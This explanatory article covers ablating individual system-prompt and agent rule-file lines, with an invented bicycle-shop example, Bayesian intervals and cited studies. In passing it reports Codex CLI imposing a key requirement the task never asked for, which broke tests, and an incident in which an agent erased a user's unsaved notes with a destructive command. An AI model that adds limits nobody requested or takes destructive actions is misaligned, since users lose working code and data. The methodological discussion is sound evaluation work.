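| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | Line 2, 63, 128, 187 and 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
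| Number of files | One, two and four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradictory rule in another file | Absent and present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For length and contradiction, a Bayesian analysis favoured no effect over an effect by factors of about 10 and 19 respectively. For position and the number of files, the experiment can't exclude effects of up to about 6 points. Adding the rule raised compliance from zero to roughly two-thirds, so in this experiment the presence of the line mattered far more than its surroundings.

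The rule's effect didn't last through every session, though. When the agent built an analytics page, it added the comment to 98% of the page components among the first three functions, but to only 14% of those from the sixteenth function on. McMillan noticed this while analysing the data, and the pattern differed between tasks. Still, a test that stopped after three functions would have greatly overestimated how well the rule worked on this task.

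A single line can also harm one agent's performance but not others'. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* tested a 278-word rule file on four agents. Three agents' scores moved by less than 2.5 points, but Codex CLI's fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. One rule required requests that a user might send twice, such as payments, to carry a key so that the program could recognise repeats. Codex CLI made parts of the program require this key where the task hadn't asked for it, so the experiment's tests, which never sent a key, failed.

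The evidence against that line is good but indirect. In all six projects where the score fell, Codex CLI mentioned the key in its messages, and it scored 100% with a neutral file of similar length. But the experiment never removed only that line, and it tested each combination of agent, project and file only once. The tests also reflect their author's reading of the rules, while the file told agents to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous.

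Studies of real projects can look more favourable to rules. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared how well project files followed a rule before and after 160 rule updates. Average compliance rose from 49.1% to 72.1%. This rise doesn't measure the effect of the updates, because nobody observed the same projects without them. Developers may have fixed the code themselves around the same time. In a survey by Cai and colleagues, 78% of developers said they change rules mainly to correct an AI's mistakes. If they do so after an unusually bad spell, compliance will tend to improve even if the new rule does nothing.

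### Why large effects and null results can both be true

The experiments measured different things. Xu and Wu counted the behaviour that their sentence asked for, while Gloaguen and Khatri mainly counted whether the whole task succeeded. A rule can change an agent's behaviour greatly without deciding many tasks. Suppose a line raises the use of the right test command from 30% to 90% of sessions, but the command makes the difference between success and failure in only one task in 20. The effect on success is then

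$$0.05\times 60=3\ \text{points}$$

Khatri's experiment would almost certainly miss this, and Gloaguen's could easily miss it too. A null result from either would not show that the agent had ignored the line.

Xu and Wu also scored only choices where the file conflicted with the code, and without the sentence the agents almost never chose the code. In an ordinary project, perhaps one choice in 50 involves an outdated rule. If the sentence changed nothing else, its average effect across all choices in such a project would be about 1.7 points instead of 87.

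The effect of removing a line also depends on the rest of the prompt. Xu and Wu's sentence was the only instruction about which source to trust. The confidence instruction repeated what the scoring rules implied, and the profile sentences may have had close equivalents elsewhere in the profile.

An average can also hide a large effect on one agent. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, the average score across the four agents fell by 7.7 points in matched comparisons, but by only 1.3 points when Codex CLI was excluded.

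The large effects also come from lines that someone already had reason to think mattered. xAI and Anthropic were looking for the cause of a known problem, and Xu and Wu wrote their sentence to fix one. Neither company published which lines made no difference when removed, so we can't tell from these cases what share of the lines in an ordinary system prompt have any effect.

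## Deciding which lines to keep, rewrite or delete

The bicycle shop can now put the results for its six lines in one table, again with invented figures. Before testing, the shop decided that a change of less than 5 percentage points in any of these behaviours wouldn't matter. A minus sign means the line makes the behaviour less common.

| Line | Behaviour scored | Messages per arm | Effect (points) | 95% credible interval | Decision |
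|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, the assistant's role | Declines requests unrelated to the shop | 40 unrelated requests | +10 | −11 to +31 | Test more |
| 2, the 80-word limit | Short reply | 1,000 ordinary messages | +2 | 0 to +4 | Keep |
| 3, "Keep replies short" | Short reply | 1,000 ordinary messages | +1 | −1 to +3 | Delete |
| 2 and 3 together | Short reply | 1,000 ordinary messages | +65 | +62 to +68 | Keep one |
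| 4, no refund promises | Promises a refund | 50 insistent customers | −27 | −42 to −12 | Keep |
| 5, injuries | Refers the customer to a person | 100 injury reports | +54 | +43 to +64 | Keep |
| 6, "Be friendly" | Friendly reply | 1,000 ordinary messages | +0.5 | −2 to +3 | Delete |

Line 4 stays because even the weakest effect in its interval, a 12-point reduction, is larger than 5 points. Line 5 stays because its effect on injury messages, which it is meant for, is also far above 5 points. Line 6 can be deleted because its whole interval lies between −5 and +5 points.

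The intervals for lines 2 and 3 also lie in that range, so the shop can delete either line, but the row for the pair shows that it can't delete both. Line 3 is the better one to delete because line 2 sets a limit the shop can check. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* gives another reason. It describes the model as more concise by default than GPT-5.5, and warns that lines such as "Keep it short" may be unnecessary and can make replies too brief. After deleting line 3, the shop should measure line 2 again.

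The interval for line 1 includes both a large benefit and a moderate harm. With 400 messages per arm and the same rates, it would narrow to about 3 to 17 points. Until the shop has run that larger test, it should keep the line, since it is short and is the only line that mentions bicycles.

Correcting the intervals for six tests makes them wider but changes none of these decisions. Line 4's interval, for example, becomes −47 to −7.

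### Rewriting a line

A line that doesn't change the model's behaviour may still have a purpose the shop cares about. OpenAI notes that labels like "friendly" are ambiguous and recommends describing the writing choices instead, such as acknowledging a customer's specific problem before giving the next step. The shop could replace line 6 with an instruction like that and test it as a new line.

Rewriting also makes sense when a line works but applies too widely. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu of Anthropic said her team found instructions in Claude Code's prompt that were right about 90% of the time and wrong otherwise. One was to always verify changes to a user interface, which is excessive when the user only wants a word replaced. Line 2 of the bicycle prompt may have the same weakness, because 80 words could be too few to explain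 a brake repair.

Clearer wording doesn't guarantee a better result. In *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026), models wrote network software from a specification, and the experimenters attacked the programs. One attack succeeded in 2 of 12 runs even though a rule covered it. Adding a worked example to the rule left the figure at 2 of 12. But with so few runs, the example's true effect on the attack's success rate could be almost 30 percentage points in either direction.

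### Harms too rare to appear in a test

Suppose the shop adds the line "Never say that a bicycle with damaged brakes is safe to ride." It tests 100 ordinary messages per arm, and no reply in either arm makes this mistake. With a uniform prior, the posterior for each rate is Beta(1, 101), and its 95% upper bound is

$$1-0.05^{1/101}\approx 2.9\%$$

If the shop gets 10,000 messages a month, a rate of 2.9% would mean 290 dangerous replies. The interval for the line's effect, about −2.9 to +2.9 points, lies within ±5, so the rule that removed line 6 would remove this line too. But the 5-point threshold was meant for friendliness, and a dangerous reply about brakes matters far more than an unfriendly one.

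Suppose the line lowers the rate of dangerous replies from 0.1% to 0.01%, which prevents nine a month. With a suitable threshold, an ordinary test would need roughly 10,700 runs per arm to detect this. The line adds only about a dozen tokens to each message, so the shop can reasonably keep it even if testing detects no benefit, as long as it causes no measurable harm elsewhere. The shop should record that it kept the line on judgement. It should use this argument only for severe harms that it can name, since otherwise someone could use it to justify keeping every line in the prompt.

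Giampieri applies similar caution to coding agents whose rules load only when the agent opens certain files. If a rule never loaded during a test, his tool labels it "unmeasured" and keeps it, because a rule for a situation that arises twice a year looks useless the rest of the time. A system prompt is always loaded, but a line in it is also untested if no test message concerns its subject.

Messages chosen to provoke the failure are much more informative. The shop could write 100 messages from customers who press for a yes, saying, for example, that a race starts in an hour and the brake is "only slightly cracked". If the assistant calls the bicycle safe in 18 replies without the line and 2 with it, the line reduces the failure rate by 16 percentage points, with an interval of 8 to 24. This shows that the assistant can make the mistake and that the line usually prevents it.

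It doesn't show how often real customers write such messages. If one message in 2,000 is like this, the shop gets five a month, and the line prevents about 0.8 dangerous replies a month, or roughly ten a year.

A test designed to provoke a failure can also fail to produce one. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed an incident in which an agent had erased unsaved notes with a destructive command. Claude Sonnet 5.5 saved the notes first in all six runs and never tried the command, so the replay couldn't show whether the safeguard against it was still needed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states more generally that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

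If a harm is serious enough, the shop shouldn't rely on a prompt line alone to prevent it. Software could hold any reply about damaged brakes until a person has read it.

### Testing the deletions together

Before it adopts the shorter prompt, the shop should compare it with the original on new messages and score every behaviour in the table. Testing lines one at a time can't replace this comparison, because redundant lines such as 2 and 3 can each look unnecessary while the other is still in the prompt. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, warns of the same problem in the instruction files of coding agents. The shop only needs to test the combination of lines it plans to delete, which takes two arms, the original prompt and the shorter one.

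The comparison has to include behaviours that the deleted lines don't mention. *When Talk Isn't Code* also deleted rules from a specification in which seven rules covered nine attacks. Removing the rule about overlaps raised the success of the two attacks it covered from 0 of 84 to 4 of 76. It also raised the success of an attack covered by another rule from 3 of 42 to 6 of 39. Across all nine attacks, success rose from 2% to 6% (p = 0.015). The counts suggest that each program faced all nine attacks, so if the calculation treated the attacks as independent, the evidence is weaker than the p-value implies.

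A line can get a low estimated effect because it is useless or because of chance, so choosing the lines with the lowest estimates tends to pick those whose effects were underestimated. Suppose 40 lines of a long prompt each raise the share of solved problems by 1 percentage point, and each estimate has a standard error of 4 points. About 16 of the lines will get a negative estimate by chance, with an average of about −2.9 points. Those estimates imply a gain of 46 points in total from deleting all 16 lines, but if the true effects add up, deleting them loses 16 points.

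Requiring the whole interval to lie within ±5 points usually protects a single important line from deletion, but it doesn't prevent this loss, because the true effect of each of the 16 lines is smaller than 5 points. The shop should therefore also apply its threshold to the effect of deleting all 16 lines together.

The joint test needs new runs of both prompts, since an unlucky batch of runs with the full prompt could have made every line look useless. It also needs new messages, because the deleted lines may happen to matter little on the old ones. The earlier estimate of about 760 messages per arm for behaviours with rates near 90% also applies. If the shorter prompt does worse, the shop can restore half of the deleted lines and test again to narrow down the cause.

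Giampieri deals with redundancy by deleting one item before testing the next. But his tool runs each task only three times with the item and three times without it. If an item raised the pass rate on its only task from 50% to 80%, the tool would delete it about half the time. The tool repeats the test when a proposed new item seems to break a task, but it doesn't repeat the test before deleting an item. His evaluation of the finished files is stronger because it used 30 tasks that the tool had not used.

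### Why results expire with the model

The decisions in the table hold for the model the shop tested. A newer model may already do what a line asks, or it may need a line that the older model didn't. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) examined whether models kept the small tests written into Python documentation when they worked on code. Claude Haiku 3 kept all of them, Haiku 3.5 removed all of them, and Haiku 4.5 kept all of them. A line asking for the tests to stay might have helped with Haiku 3.5 but would have been unnecessary for the other two.

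Better average performance doesn't rule out such reversals. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) replaced models with newer versions and kept the prompt the same. Some newer versions scored better overall but got individual items wrong that the older versions had got right. In nearly all the model families, a prompt with a detailed rubric caused far more of these regressions than a simpler prompt did.

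A line that had no effect can also start to matter after a model upgrade. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra follows instructions better than earlier models but can be more sensitive to information in its context, and unclear or conflicting guidance may make it stop working early. If the shop had kept a useless line because it seemed harmless, that line could then cause problems.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running a fixed set of tests whenever the model or prompt changes. A fixed set makes models easy to compare, but choosing lines repeatedly by their results on the same messages reintroduces the selection problem. The shop should therefore set aside some new messages for the final comparison.

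Hassanzadeh Aliabadi suggests recording which model made each rule necessary and when to test it again. Replaying his 30 sessions took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, so regular retests needn't be expensive.

Few developers record why they added a line. In a study of 1,867 software projects, Chakrabarti found a recorded reason for only 0.9% of instructions. In a separate experiment, models maintained prompts over 51 rounds. The prompts ended up 211% larger than necessary, but only 1.4% larger when notes explained why each instruction was there. With or without notes, the prompts met only 44% of the hidden requirements.

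### Anthropic's removal of 80% of a system prompt

The largest published deletion is in Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). On 24 July, the company said it had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations".

The claim applies only to Anthropic's most advanced models. Wu told Willison that the company now has a different system prompt for each model and that older models still get the full one. She described the 80% as a reduction in tokens, which doesn't mean four in five lines had no effect, because a few long examples can take up more tokens than dozens of short rules.

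Anthropic also moved or rewrote some of the text instead of deleting it. It put the instructions for code review and verification into separate guides that the agent opens when it needs them, and moved advice about tools into the tools' descriptions. It replaced a rule against most code comments with an instruction to match the surrounding code. The new prompt may therefore work well partly because the agent still gets much of the old guidance in another form.

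"No measurable loss" also depends on how small a loss the evaluations could detect. Anthropic didn't publish the number of runs, uncertainty intervals or the smallest effect it would consider important. Coding evaluations may miss changes that annoy users, such as an agent stopping after two of five steps to ask whether to continue. Wu said the team isn't completely confident in its tests of prompt changes and that its tests of such behaviours are still incomplete. The word limit that Anthropic withdrew in April had also passed several weeks of internal testing.

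OpenAI reports that shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of its internal coding tests and used 41–66% fewer tokens, though it calls these figures directional. It advises developers to remove one group of instructions at a time and rerun the same evaluations. This is a good way to start, but if two groups contain similar instructions, removing either group alone may have no effect even though removing both could. The final prompt therefore still needs a test with all the deletions made together.

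### What a report must state

Readers can judge a claim about a prompt line only if they know how the experimenter measured it. For line 4, the bicycle shop should state the following:

| Item | What the shop should report |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, service, settings and dates of the runs |
| Full prompt | All six lines in order |
| Edit | Line 4 deleted and the later lines renumbered |
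| Inputs | Messages from customers who insist on a refund, and how the shop chose them |
| Scorer | The judge model, its instructions and its error rates in each arm |
| Runs per arm | 50, with one run per message and different messages in each arm |
| Result and interval method | −27 points (−42 to −12), from separate beta posteriors with uniform priors |
| Number of lines tested | Six, plus lines 2 and 3 as a pair |

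The report should state how many lines were tested, because without that number a reader can't tell whether a large effect is just the largest of many chance results. It should also include the lines that showed no effect and any tests that went wrong. Giampieri does this well, reporting that his tool kept only two of four additions known to be good and gave the expected result on only two of four items planted to test its deletions.
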